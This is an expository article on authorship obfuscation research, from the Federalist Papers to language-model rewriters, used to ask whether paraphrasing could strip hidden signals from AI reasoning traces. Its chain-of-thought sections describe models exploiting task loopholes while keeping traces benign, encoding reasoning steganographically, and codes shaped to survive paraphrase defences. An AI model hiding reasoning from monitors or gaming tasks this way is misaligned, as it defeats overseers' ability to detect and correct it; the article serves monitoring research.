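# How Much Hidden Signal Survives Rewriting: Evidence from Authorship Obfuscation

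## Writing style as a hidden signal, and the question about AI reasoning

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, used mainly to identify who wrote a text. It works because writers can express an idea in many ways but tend to fall back on the same ones. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, gives six versions of a single sentence, including "We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". The message does not determine which version a writer picks, and most readers will not notice the choice. But such choices recur, and over a few thousand words they form a pattern that a program can recognise.

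Authorship obfuscation means changing a text so that its author is harder to identify while the meaning stays the same. Researchers have been testing ways to do this for about two decades, and their results bear on a newer problem. AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to monitor the models. Some researchers worry that this text could come to carry information its human readers cannot see. One proposed remedy is to reword the text. Obfuscation researchers have measured how well rewording removes one hidden signal, the writer's identity.

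### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published essays under the shared name "Publius" urging ratification of the United States Constitution. The day before his fatal duel in 1804, Hamilton gave his lawyer a list of who had written each essay, according to *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025). Madison contradicted the list in 1818, leaving the authorship of twelve essays in dispute between him and Hamilton.

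Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike. In a 1941 count, their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, therefore turned to single words. They distrusted words like "war", whose frequency depends on the topic, and preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which carry little meaning of their own and which every writer needs whatever the subject. They found that "upon" was the best single discriminator. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. There is no official list of function words, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) points out, and many researchers use the hundred or two hundred most frequent words in their texts. Mosteller and Wallace started with 70 common words, widened the pool to 165 words of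 various kinds and kept 30 for the final analysis.

They explain the arithmetic with the word "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. In a 2,000-word essay, the expected count is then 0.5 for Hamilton and 1 for Madison. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a word with expected count λ appears exactly x times with probability e^(−λ)λ^x/x!. Four occurrences have a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, so finding "also" four times multiplies the odds for Madison by about ten. Each further word has its own ratio, and the ratios can be multiplied together if the words vary independently. No single word has to be decisive, because ten words that each favour Madison by two to one give combined odds of 1,024 to one.

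Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve essays. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, at 80 to one after they had reduced the odds to allow for their approximations, and next weakest for No. 56, at 800 to one. The raw odds for the others ran into the millions, but they warned that even thousands to one may be too high once one allows for blunders and events outside the model. The attribution has held up in Jeong and Rockova's reanalysis, which used modern methods. The model that did best on essays of known authorship used function words, and it also favoured Madison. It separated the two men's known essays more cleanly than general-purpose text representations from a GPT model did.

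TIME magazine ended its report on the study by asking whether Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison, editing them later, struck out every "upon". Mosteller and Wallace had considered heavy revision and thought it unlikely, partly on historical grounds and partly because Madison would have had to make enormous changes to bring all the word rates into line with his own. Their breakdown of the evidence supports this view, because eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together counted for more than "upon" did, and an editor looking only for "upon" would have left them alone. But Wang reports that Kacmarcik and Gamon, working on the same essays in 2006, needed to change only fourteen words per thousand to overturn the result of a standard attribution method. They altered the word counts directly and didn't have to produce a readable essay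 with those counts, so it remains unclear whether an editor could do the same.

### What a modern feature set counts

Attributors, the programs that name a text's likely author, now count far more than thirty words. The best-known collection of features is Writeprints, which Abbasi and Chen introduced in 2008. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) describes a reduced version, Writeprints-Static, as one of the most widely used feature sets in the field. The documentation of *writeprints-static*, an open-source program that reproduces it, lists 557 features. Of these, 403 are for function words, 22 for the frequency of each part of speech, 59 for common sequences of two or three characters, and eight for punctuation. The rest include features for single letters, digits, special characters, average word length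 and the share of words that appear only once or twice.

Character sequences are an easy way to capture habits of style that the program cannot otherwise detect, such as a fondness for "-ing" forms or for one spelling over another. They also vary with the subject of a text, because they pick up its nouns too, and so they blur the line between style and topic that Mosteller and Wallace worked hard to draw.

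A classifier trained on samples from known authors learns which combinations of features go with each author. Wang demonstrates this with 17 authors, about 6,500 words from each, using only function-word frequencies. The classifier ranked the true author of a withheld sample first, with a probability of 0.18, against 0.06 for a random guess. Wang then translated the sample from English into German and back, and the classifier ranked the true author third. The demonstration covers only one text, and the two versions are less equivalent in meaning than Wang suggests. A product described as "one of a kind" came back as an "asing" product, and Google's majority "over" its competitors became a majority "via" them.

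### Choosing, checking and naming

Wang's demonstration is a case of attribution, in which the attributor must pick the author from a closed list of candidates. Verification means deciding whether one particular person wrote the text. It needs no such list, so it suits historical documents, where the true author may be someone nobody has thought of. Open-ended naming is harder than either, because the reader must name the author from the text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that the strongest current AI models can often do this for writers whose work was likely in their training data.

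A study's accuracy is meaningful only in relation to the task it set. Thirty per cent would be worse than guessing between two authors but remarkable among 100,000, where Narayanan and colleagues achieved a little over 20 per cent in 2012. How well rewriting hides an author also depends on the task. If it moves the true author from first place to third, attribution fails in the strict sense, but an investigator still has a shortlist of three people to interview.

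Stylometry also has its own conditions, which according to Wang include several thousand words of reference text from each candidate, usually several hundred words of the disputed text, a rough match in genre, and a text that nobody else has thoroughly edited. A rewriter, meaning any person or program that rewords a text, tries to break the last condition.

### Reasoning traces and encoded reasoning

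A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A model asked to repair a program, for instance, may note which test fails, guess at a cause, try a change and reconsider. People who oversee AI systems are interested in the trace because it is in ordinary language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that an overseer can look in the trace for an intention to misbehave, such as a plan to rig the test instead of repairing the program, and that on sufficiently difficult tasks the model cannot leave out its written steps because it needs them to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes this opportunity in its subtitle as new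 and fragile.

Monitoring a model's reasoning trace is fragile largely because of training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments on this. Models penalised for bad reasoning in the trace kept exploiting loopholes in their tasks while their traces looked benign, and models penalised for particular strings of text began to encode their reasoning. The review also cites an evaluation in which most current frontier models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly.

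In encoded reasoning, a model's written reasoning carries information that the model can use but an ordinary reader cannot see. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of one message inside another that looks innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that text with hidden content can look entirely normal, and that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a strangely worded trace from OpenAI's o3 model and say they cannot tell whether it contains hidden content or is such a by-product.

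Anwar and colleagues base their own definition on usefulness. They compare how much a trace improves the task performance of two readers of similar ability, only one of whom knows the code, and call the difference the steganographic gap. For example, if both readers get 50% of answers right without the trace, and with it the reader who knows the code gets 80% and the other gets 60%, the gains are 30 and 10 points and the gap is 20. The second reader therefore can't use two thirds of the trace's usable information. If a trace helps both readers equally, the gap is zero, even if the trace looks strange.

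If the extra information is in the choice of words, a second model can paraphrase the trace, keeping its meaning, before the first model reads it again and continues. This should remove the code while preserving the reasoning that a human can follow. Paraphrasing also serves as a test. If the first model performs worse on the reworded trace, either it was relying on something besides the meaning or the paraphraser garbled the meaning. Equal performance is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no code or one that the paraphraser failed to disturb. Anwar and colleagues do consider hidden content that resists paraphrasing.

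### Formatting, wording and meaning

Whether a hidden signal survives rewriting depends largely on whether it lies in the formatting, the wording, or the meaning. Formatting includes layout and characters. For example, people who learned to type on a typewriter often put two spaces after a full stop, and a program can remove the extra space without changing any words. Hamilton's "upon" was a signal in the wording. A signal in the meaning can survive even a good paraphrase. If a restaurant critic complained about the bread in every review, regular readers would recognize the column without a byline, and paraphrasing it would not hide the author because a good paraphrase would keep the complaint.

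The point about the critic holds for any signal that can be worked out from a text's meaning alone. If m(x) is the meaning of a text x, such a signal is g(m(x)) for some rule g. A perfect paraphraser R preserves the meaning of every text, so m(R(x)) = m(x) and therefore g(m(R(x))) = g(m(x)). Anyone who knows the rule can still read the same signal after paraphrasing, and a paraphraser that preserves meaning better only transmits it more reliably. Removing the signal requires changing what the text says, which in a reasoning trace may mean cutting a step the model needs.

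Keeping the meaning also does not guarantee that a signal in the wording disappears. A paraphraser that returns its input unchanged preserves the meaning perfectly and removes nothing. The signal is certain to disappear only if the new text depends on the meaning alone, as if someone had written out the content with no memory of the original phrasing. Real rewriters work from the original sentence and keep much of its wording. In Wang's sample, most of the words were unchanged after both translations.

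The border between wording and meaning is not sharp either. Desai and colleagues separate a text's prose, meaning its words, from its ideas, which include its claims, events and organisation. By that definition the order of the points is part of the ideas, yet a paraphraser might swap two sentences and think nothing was lost. A reader can also miss a signal that is present in the ideas. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%.

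### Accident and design

An author's style, such as Hamilton's use of "upon", is mostly unintentional and does not adapt to attempts to remove it. Encoded content in a reasoning trace would be there because training had rewarded it or the model intended it, so it could be harder to remove. If developers paraphrased traces throughout training, only codes that survived paraphrasing would keep earning reward, and those might well be the ones carried by the text's meaning rather than its wording.

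In another respect, style is harder to remove by rewriting than an encoded message. It is spread over hundreds of small habits, so some remain when others are lost, and it needs to convey very little, since picking one author out of 17 takes only about four bits of information from an entire text. A code that carried real reasoning would have to convey much more, at the step where the model needed it, and one changed word might spoil it. A paraphraser could therefore destroy an encoded message while leaving the author recognisable, or defeat every attribution method while preserving a code that training had shaped to survive paraphrasing.

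## Setting a baseline and measuring what is left

To work out how much of an identifying signal survives rewriting, one needs the attributor's accuracy on the original text, its accuracy on the rewritten text, and the accuracy that guessing would give. The surviving share combines them:

surviving share = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With N equally likely candidates, chance accuracy is 1/N. Subtracting it matters most when there are few candidates. Suppose an attributor choosing between two authors falls from 90% accuracy to 70%. It retains 78% of its raw accuracy, but its advantage over chance has fallen from 40 points to 20, so the surviving share is 50%. A share of 100% means that rewriting did not lower accuracy, and a share of zero means that the attributor now does no better than guessing. The share can be negative if rewriting steers the attributor towards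 the wrong people.

The accuracy before obfuscation is the hardest of these numbers to get right. It should be the attributor's accuracy on undisguised text of the same kind and on the same subject. The best-known experiment in the field used a different baseline.

### Accuracy in bits

Accuracy also puts a floor under the amount of information a text carries about its author. The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. For N equally likely authors it can take this form:

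I ≥ log₂N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the attributor's guess gives about the true author. The term log₂N is the uncertainty about the author before anyone reads the text, which is 3.32 bits for ten candidates. The error rate e is the fraction of texts the attributor assigns to the wrong person. The function h(e) = −e log₂e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) measures the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. It peaks at one bit when the attributor is right half the time and is zero when the attributor is always right or always wrong.

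Scarlett and Cevher explain the two subtracted terms as the information that someone who has heard the guess still lacks. Learning whether the guess is right takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, N − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The guess must have supplied at least the rest of the original log₂N bits. For example, an attributor that is right 36.6% of the time with ten candidates has an error rate of 0.634, so its guesses carry at least 3.32 − 0.95 − 2.01 = 0.36 bits.

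The attributor works from the text, so its guess cannot carry more information about the author than the text does (the data processing inequality). The text therefore also carries at least 0.36 bits. The guess does not set a maximum, because an attributor can fail to use any amount of the information in the text.

### Forty-five writers in disguise

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether ordinary people could hide their writing style from a program. They recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 45 of 100 who followed the instructions. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood as if for a college application while trying to hide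 their style, with no guidance on how to do it. In the other, they narrated their day in the third person, imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy after reading an extract from *The Road*.

Participants took about an hour on average to finish the whole job. They were generally neither professional writers nor familiar with stylometry. Many said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their prose, and their texts do have shorter sentences and simpler words.

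Brennan and colleagues ran three attributors on the new passages. One was a neural network using nine simple measures such as average sentence length. Another compared vocabulary, giving more weight to words with many synonyms, since a writer who uses "verdant" has chosen it over several alternatives. The third was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, with the Writeprints-Static features. For each pool size from five to forty candidates, the researchers drew 1,000 random pools and averaged the results. On the disguised passages, only the support vector machine stayed above chance. On the McCarthy imitations, accuracy was around chance or below, and depending on the attributor, up to 67% of the imitations were misidentified as McCarthy's own work.

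In a survey of text analysis for cybercrime investigations, Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022) report that attribution accuracy with forty candidate authors fell from over 80% to under 10% when writers disguised their style, and to under 5% when they imitated someone else's. Guessing would give 2.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that less than a tenth of the signal, measured as accuracy above guessing, survived disguise, and about 3% at most survived imitation.

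### What the missing control group concealed

The figure of over 80% came from tenfold cross-validation on the writers' old work. In this procedure, researchers divide the texts into ten parts, train the attributor on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until they have tested it on every part. Brennan and colleagues had pooled each writer's documents and cut them into passages of about 500 words. The training and test texts could therefore contain pieces of the same term paper, which an attributor could match by subject. It could not match the disguised passages this way, because they were about a neighbourhood or a day at home.

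The fall in accuracy thus had two causes, the new assignment and the disguise. Nobody had written the neighbourhood essay in their normal style, so the data could not show how much each cause contributed.

Riddell, Wang and Juola (2021), in *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation*, noted that results in frequently cited attribution papers are difficult to reproduce. The same researchers later filled this gap in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026), which began by rerunning the 2012 analysis on the original texts. Their support vector machine reached 82.1% accuracy in cross-validation with forty candidates, almost exactly the published figure, and its accuracy dropped steeply on both kinds of disguised passage. The original measurements were therefore sound, but the baseline was still in doubt.

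They then repeated the experiment with 65 new writers, using work collected in spring 2019. Each writer supplied about 6,500 words of earlier prose and wrote one essay describing their neighbourhood. The writers were randomly assigned to three groups: 21 received no instructions about style (the control group), 27 tried to disguise their writing, and 17 imitated McCarthy. In the 2012 study, by contrast, each strategy had its own topic and the disguised passage always came first, so differences between the strategies could have come from the topic or the order.

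The control group's essays were hard to attribute even though the writers were not trying to disguise their writing. The support vector machine identified 48.9% of them with five candidates, 36.6% with ten and 30.2% with twenty. These rates are well above chance but far below what people had expected from cross-validation.

A rough calculation suggests how much the old baseline exaggerated the effect. Attribution accuracy on the original corpus was 82.1% with forty candidates and, if anything, would be higher with ten, since attribution gets easier with fewer candidates. The disguise group's accuracy with ten candidates was 14.0%, a drop of 68.1 points. But the control group, which used no disguise, had already dropped 45.5 points, two thirds of that amount. The surviving share for disguise is about 6% when measured from 82.1%, but 15% when measured from the control group. For imitation,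 the two figures are 16% and 43%. The calculation mixes two sets of writers, so these results are only approximate, but an error of this size could easily make a partial defence look nearly complete.

### The results with ten candidates

Wang and colleagues also used Google Translate to put the control group's essays through round-trip translation, in which a text is translated into one or more other languages and then back. They did this with German, with Japanese, and with German followed by Japanese. The table gives their accuracies for the support vector machine, and the surviving share and Fano bound calculated from them. The share for disguise, for example, is (14.0 − 10) / (36.6 − 10), or 4.0 / 26.6.

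| Ten candidates | Accuracy | Surviving share | Information in the guess, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control essays | 36.6% | 100% | 0.36 bits |
| Disguise | 14.0% | 15% | 0.01 bits |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 21.5% | 43% | 0.08 bits |
| Round trip through Japanese | 23.6% | 51% | 0.11 bits |
| Round trip through German | 26.5% | 62% | 0.16 bits |
| Round trip through German and Japanese | 28.9% | 71% | 0.20 bits |
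| Guessing | 10.0% | 0% | 0 bits |

The minimum information falls faster than the share of above-chance accuracy that survives. Round-trip translation through Japanese leaves half of the accuracy above chance but less than a third of the minimum information, because the first few points of accuracy above chance add very little to the bound. The translated essays could still hold a third or more of the information in the originals, since the figures for both are minimums and the true amounts could have a different ratio.

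The differences between the translation routes are also less secure than they look. Wang and colleagues report that every strategy reduced accuracy at every pool size, with p-values below 0.001. But their tests treat the 1,000 random pools as independent observations, even though the same few people appear in them repeatedly. With 21 writers in the control group, only 21 different pools of twenty are possible. At that size, an accuracy of 30.2% is about six essays out of 21, and the 19.6% that remained after the Japanese round trip is about four. It would be surprising if two translations really hid an author less well than one, but these results don't require an explanation for that, because with ten candidates the Japanese route and the double route differ by 5.3 points, or about one essay.

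The stronger evidence is that all three routes lowered accuracy at every pool size, and that a simpler attributor, which counted only 512 function words, gave similar results. But all the tests used the same 21 essays, so the surviving shares are best read as roughly half to three quarters.

The size of the candidate pool affects disguise and translation differently. For the Japanese round trip, the surviving share is 51% with five candidates, 55% with fifteen and 58% with twenty. For disguise, it is 33% with five, 3% with fifteen and slightly below zero with twenty, so the figure means little without the number of candidates. One possible reason for the drop is that a disguised essay often resembles someone else's writing, and a larger pool is more likely to include that person. Brennan and colleagues had noticed that other people's disguised passages tended to be attributed to certain writers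 whenever those writers were among the candidates.

Disguise also worked better than imitation in the replication, the reverse of the original result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people vary in how well they can follow the instructions, and that McCarthy's style may be easier to imitate when narrating a day than when describing a neighbourhood. With only 17 imitators, chance could also have contributed to the difference.

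### Only the translations test rewriting

The people who disguised their style or imitated McCarthy wrote new essays, so they could choose what to say as well as how to say it. Someone who normally qualified every claim could make only claims that needed no qualification, and someone who often told anecdotes could leave them out. A paraphraser cannot do this because it must keep the content of the text it is given. The surviving shares of 15% and 43% therefore measure how well people can write unlike themselves, which is a different skill from paraphrasing.

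Round-trip translation starts from a finished text and tries to preserve its meaning. It also allows a cleaner comparison, because the same 21 essays appear before and after translation, whereas the disguised and control essays came from different people. The table's shares for round-trip translation, which are between 51% and 71%, are therefore the relevant ones for judging whether a paraphraser can remove a signal from a text.

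Brennan and colleagues had also tried translation, on a smaller collection from 12 writers, and judged that it was not a viable way to hide authorship because it lowered accuracy too little and often damaged the text. After translation into German and back, a sentence from *The Road* about the things you put into your head being there forever became "Remember that the things that you are dead set on always there, he said." Google Translate has since replaced its statistical method with a neural network, and Wang and colleagues found that the meaning usually survived, with exceptions such as a drywall "installator" becoming drywall "information" after translation through German.

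Some sentences also came back unchanged. "It is a really perfect place to live" was translated into Japanese and back without any change, and Wang and colleagues saw the same thing elsewhere, especially with short sentences. Part of the surviving share may therefore reflect text that the translator never reworded, and a more thorough paraphraser might leave less behind. The published accuracies do not show how large that part is.

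### When accuracy falls to chance

When an attributor scores at chance, the text may still contain signal that the attributor failed to find. The Fano lower bound on the text's information about its author is then zero. Every text meets that bound, so with ten candidates the real amount could be anything up to 3.32 bits.

Constructed examples can make the gap as wide as possible. If ten people write identically except that each always leaves a different number of spaces after a full stop, an attributor that counts words will do no better than chance, while one that counts spaces will identify all ten. An attributor that always ranks the true author second has zero accuracy, which is worse than chance, and a negative surviving share. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every author by taking the second name on the list, so the full ranking contains all 3.32 bits. The Fano bound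 gives only log₂10 − log₂9, or 0.15 bits, because it counts only the one candidate that each wrong guess eliminates.

The 2012 translation tests showed a similar but less extreme difference between methods. After a round trip through Japanese, the neural network's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 44.4%. The synonym-based attributor scored 84.5% before translation and 84.8% after Google translated the text by the same route. Depending on which method they used, a researcher could have concluded that translation removed a good part of the signal or none of it. The synonym method ignores the 319 most common English words and looks for rarer words that the disputed text shares with a candidate's known writing, many of which may well survive translation. Its success shows that the translated passages still contained plenty of clues to their authors, but some of the shared words probably reflect the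 subject of the texts and not the author's word choice, so it does not prove that those clues were purely stylistic.

Even when deliberate disguise defeats one attribution method, signal may remain in the text. Juola and Vescovi ran other methods on the 12-writer collection, and according to Brennan and colleagues, some of them resisted the disguise. Peersman and colleagues describe later work in which Juola used a program to detect whether writers in the same collection were disguising their style. The program recognised five of six deceptive documents and correctly classified 22 of 28 honest ones, so the attempt to write differently had left a pattern. That pattern doesn't identify the author, but an investigator who detects it knows not to trust an attribution method that assumes the style is genuine.

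How much a failed reading proves therefore depends on who else might read the text, as it does with the steganographic gap. In authorship research, the obvious stronger reader is an adaptive attributor, which has trained on rewritten texts. The attributors in both the 2012 study and its replication were fixed, meaning they were trained only on each person's original writing and then tested on the disguised or translated version.

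## Rewriting methods and what each costs in meaning

Round-trip translation changes an author's style only as a side effect. Other programs change it on purpose, and their designers have had to decide what counts as success besides hiding the author, since a program could defeat any attributor by replacing every essay with the same unrelated text.

PAN, a series of text forensics competitions, ran an authorship obfuscation task from 2016 to 2018 and judged entries by three criteria. Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, call an obfuscator safe if nobody can attribute its texts to the original author, sound if its texts are paraphrases of the originals, and sensible if they are well formed and inconspicuous. Soundness is also called semantic preservation, the degree to which a rewritten text keeps the original's meaning. Replacing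 a text with a soup recipe meets every criterion except soundness, while leaving it unchanged fails only on safety. According to PAN's task page, *Author Masking*, software assessed safety and human reviewers assessed the other two criteria.

### Rules and averages

The safest program in the competition was a rule-based 2017 entry by Castro, Ortega and Muñoz. *A Girl Has A Name* (2020) describes its steps. The program counts contractions ("don't") and full forms ("do not") and converts the more common kind into the other. It deletes discourse markers, explanatory phrases set beside a noun, and anything in brackets that contains no name. Then it replaces words with synonyms that the text has not yet used. The deletions remove content as well as style. For example, "My neighbour, a retired judge, thinks the contract is void" is much weaker evidence once "a retired judge" is deleted.

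Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, assumed that writers can be recognised by how they depart from the norm. Their program calculates target values for features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of very common words, using the competition's training texts and four old books, including *War and Peace* and a surgery manual. It then splits the document into parts of up to 50 words and edits each part to bring it closer to the targets. If the document's sentences are too short, the program joins them with a comma or semicolon and a randomly chosen "and", "as" or "yet". If they are too long, it splits them at "and". It also replaces common words with synonyms or broader terms, or rare words with their dictionary definitions, and adds noise, such as switches between British and American spelling.

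Some of these rules change the meaning by design. "Yet" signals a contrast and "as" can signal a cause, so choosing between them at random adds claims the author never made. Another rule turns "book of John" into "John's book", but the published pattern matches any two words around "of" and would also turn "one of them" into "them's one". The program also overshot its target for very common words in the competition documents, cutting them from 52% of the text to 45% when the target was 50%. Karadzhov and colleagues later made the program track how much each feature needed to change.

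To measure safety, Potthast and colleagues ran seven obfuscators against 44 authorship verifiers. An obfuscator scored points for each correct "same author" verdict it reversed, and more points when the verifier was good and the case was easy. The rule-based program by Castro and colleagues scored 43% of the available points. The most cautious program, which applied twenty small rules, scored 10%. An assessor gave the cautious program nearly the top grade for sensibleness and called its texts "passable" paraphrases, while Castro's texts were readable but "incorrect". Potthast and colleagues concluded that the existing programs were either somewhat safe or readable and faithful, but not both.

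The evidence on safety is much better than the evidence on meaning, for which one person graded three texts from each program. Zhai and colleagues describe the program by Castro and colleagues as one of the few judged "passable" and even "correct" for soundness, which contradicts the 2018 overview. With so few texts, the verdict could easily depend on which passages the assessor read.

### Searching for changes that work

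*A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) introduced Mutant-X, a genetic algorithm, which makes random variants of a text, keeps the best and varies them again. Unlike a fixed rule, which applies whether or not it helps to hide the author, Mutant-X tests its changes against an attributor after every round. In each round it makes five new copies of each surviving document and replaces up to 5% of the words in every copy with near neighbours in a word embedding, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. It also crosses some pairs of copies by joining the first half of one to the second half of the other. Then it scores them all and keeps the best five. A run ends when the attributor names the wrong author or after 25 rounds. Mutant-X makes up to 100 runs and returns the successful version that overlaps most with the original.

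The score for a candidate text x is

F = 1 / (αC + (1 − α)(1 − M))

where C is the attributor's confidence in the true author and M is the candidate's similarity to the original on METEOR, a measure of word overlap. Mahmood and colleagues set α to 0.75, so hiding the author counts three times as much as overlap. A copy with C = 0.6 and M = 0.9 scores 2.1. One with C = 0.2 and M = 0.6 scores 4.0, so the search prefers it, although it has drifted much further from the original.

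With five candidate authors, Mutant-X cut the accuracy of a Writeprints-Static attributor from 87% to 23%. Chance is 20%, so about 4% of the above-chance accuracy survived. But this same attributor had guided the search. A different type of classifier using the same features scored 90% both before and after, and the accuracy of a vote among several attributors fell only from 93% to 90%. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) retrained the original type of attributor on the same data, changing only the randomness in training, and Mutant-X's success rate dropped from 60% to 17%. The search had mostly found changes that fooled one attributor and left the style in place, which fits with the fact that Zhai and colleagues later recovered authors from Mutant-X's output.

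Gröndahl and Asokan's own program, ParChoice, makes a wider range of changes. It can turn an active sentence into a passive one, rephrase a question or a negation, swap equivalent auxiliaries such as "should" and "ought to", and insert spelling mistakes. It also takes replacements from a database of about 246,000 paraphrase pairs and from WordNet, a dictionary of word senses. A filter rejects database phrases that do not fit the sentence's grammar, and the program adjusts WordNet's synonyms to the right tense or number. It combines these changes to produce many versions of each sentence, then uses an attributor to find the version least like the author's writing.

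How ParChoice chooses among possible paraphrases strongly affects how much of the signal survives. In one test, an attributor had to decide which of two bloggers had written a sentence, and was right 91% of the time on the originals. When ParChoice picked paraphrases at random, accuracy fell to 81%, a surviving share of 76%. When it picked them using a simple substitute attributor trained on other text, accuracy fell to 70%, a share of 49%. When it had access to the same attributor that would judge the result, accuracy fell to 44%, which is below chance. The METEOR scores for the three versions were 51, 46 and 41 out of 100, so better targeting reduced overlap with the original somewhat but removed far more of the signal. The 70% figure is the realistic one, since someone hiding from an investigator rarely has the investigator's software.

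ParChoice can change a sentence's meaning even when it works as intended. One of its published examples turns "John didn't see Mary" into "I don't think John saw Mary". The paraphrase presents a fact as a belief, which would matter in a witness statement.

### What word overlap misses

METEOR, a measure first used to judge machine translation, matches the words of two texts. It counts exact matches, words with the same stem, synonyms and some listed phrases. It then calculates precision, the share of the new text's words that have a match, and recall, the share of the original's words that do. The score is the average of the two, minus a penalty if the matched words come in a different order. Mutant-X beat its competitors on this measure, averaging 0.51 against 0.38.

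Gröndahl and Asokan then read the sentences. They took 81 that every program had changed and judged whether each result was an acceptable paraphrase.

| Program | METEOR (out of 100) | Acceptable paraphrases | Words replaced by an opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging program (Karadzhov and colleagues) | 43–47 | 44% | 0 |
| Mutant-X | 53–57 | 32% | 19 |
| ParChoice | 65–77 | 60% | 1 |
| ParChoice, then Mutant-X | 60–66 | 53% | 2 |

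Mutant-X has a higher METEOR score than the averaging program but fewer acceptable paraphrases. Its errors included changing "more" to "less" and "easier" to "harder". Opposites occur in the same contexts, so they sit close together in a word embedding, and Mutant-X's correction for this only separates words of opposite sentiment. METEOR counts such an error as one unmatched word, so it lowers the score about as much as when the averaging program adds a harmless "Additionally" to the start of a sentence. Mutant-X also has an unfair advantage because it uses METEOR to choose its output. ParChoice's score is high at least partly because it changed only 6% to 25% of the sentences in a document, and METEOR counts the rest as perfect matches.

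Human raters catch reversed meanings, but they are expensive and the samples are small. Gröndahl and Asokan asked 20 people to rate how well rewritten restaurant reviews kept their meaning. ParChoice averaged 2.7 out of 5, which is low but well above the 0.8 to 1.7 scored by three neural networks. Raters who judge one sentence at a time can also miss damage to the whole text. The cautious PAN entry left most sentences unchanged but reordered them, which only a reader of the full text would notice. Gröndahl and Asokan's 2019 survey, *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, concluded that no automatic method could yet reliably hide an author and remain faithful to the text.

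### Rewriting with language models

Language models made it possible to replace whole phrases and sentences with fluent alternatives, and recent methods differ mainly in how they steer the model.

*ALISON* (Xing, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name that looks for the parts of a text that reveal most about its author. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ranking phrases by how strongly they mark a style and then replacing them. According to *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025), it works on patterns of characters and of parts of speech. If a writer often puts an adverb before the verb, as in "quickly ran", ALISON would target those phrases and leave the others. Xing and colleagues report that it hid the origin of ChatGPT's texts from four attribution systems with minimal change to the texts' meaning.

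*JAMDEC* (2024) rewrites text with constrained decoding, which limits the words a language model can choose as it generates. For example, the output may have to contain certain words from the original, which preserves the content while the rest of the sentence varies. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) summarises JAMDEC's procedure as generating far more versions than necessary, making them diverse, and filtering out the bad ones. This suits small models, whose average output is poor but whose best output may be good. The words kept from the original can still identify the author if the author chose them out of habit.

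*StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) treats style as a set of separate dimensions, such as formality, sentiment and how much a text reads like a story. For each dimension, it uses a small set of extra weights to push a language model in one direction, and it can combine several of these sets. This makes the changes easy to explain to the user. *RL-Finetuned LLMs* argues that adjusting dimensions shared by all writers may not remove the habits peculiar to one. Changing some dimensions also changes the content. For example, making a hotel review more positive changes what it says about the hotel.

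The simplest method is to ask a language model for a paraphrase without mentioning style. Khan and colleagues compare this with their own method, in which the model first reads five samples of an author's work and describes the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites a new text with instructions to suppress those traits and keep the content. Unlike Mutant-X, their method does not use an attributor.

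### Differential privacy

All these methods have passed or failed tests against particular attributors, and a better attributor might reverse the result. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds against every reader. A rewriter R that involves some randomness satisfies it if, for any two texts x and x′ and any output y,

P(R(x) = y) ≤ e^ε · P(R(x′) = y)

The parameter ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much the output can reveal about the input. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the input was. If a reader knows that the original was one of two equally likely texts, the probability of picking the right one from the output is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), no matter how much training the reader has had. This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

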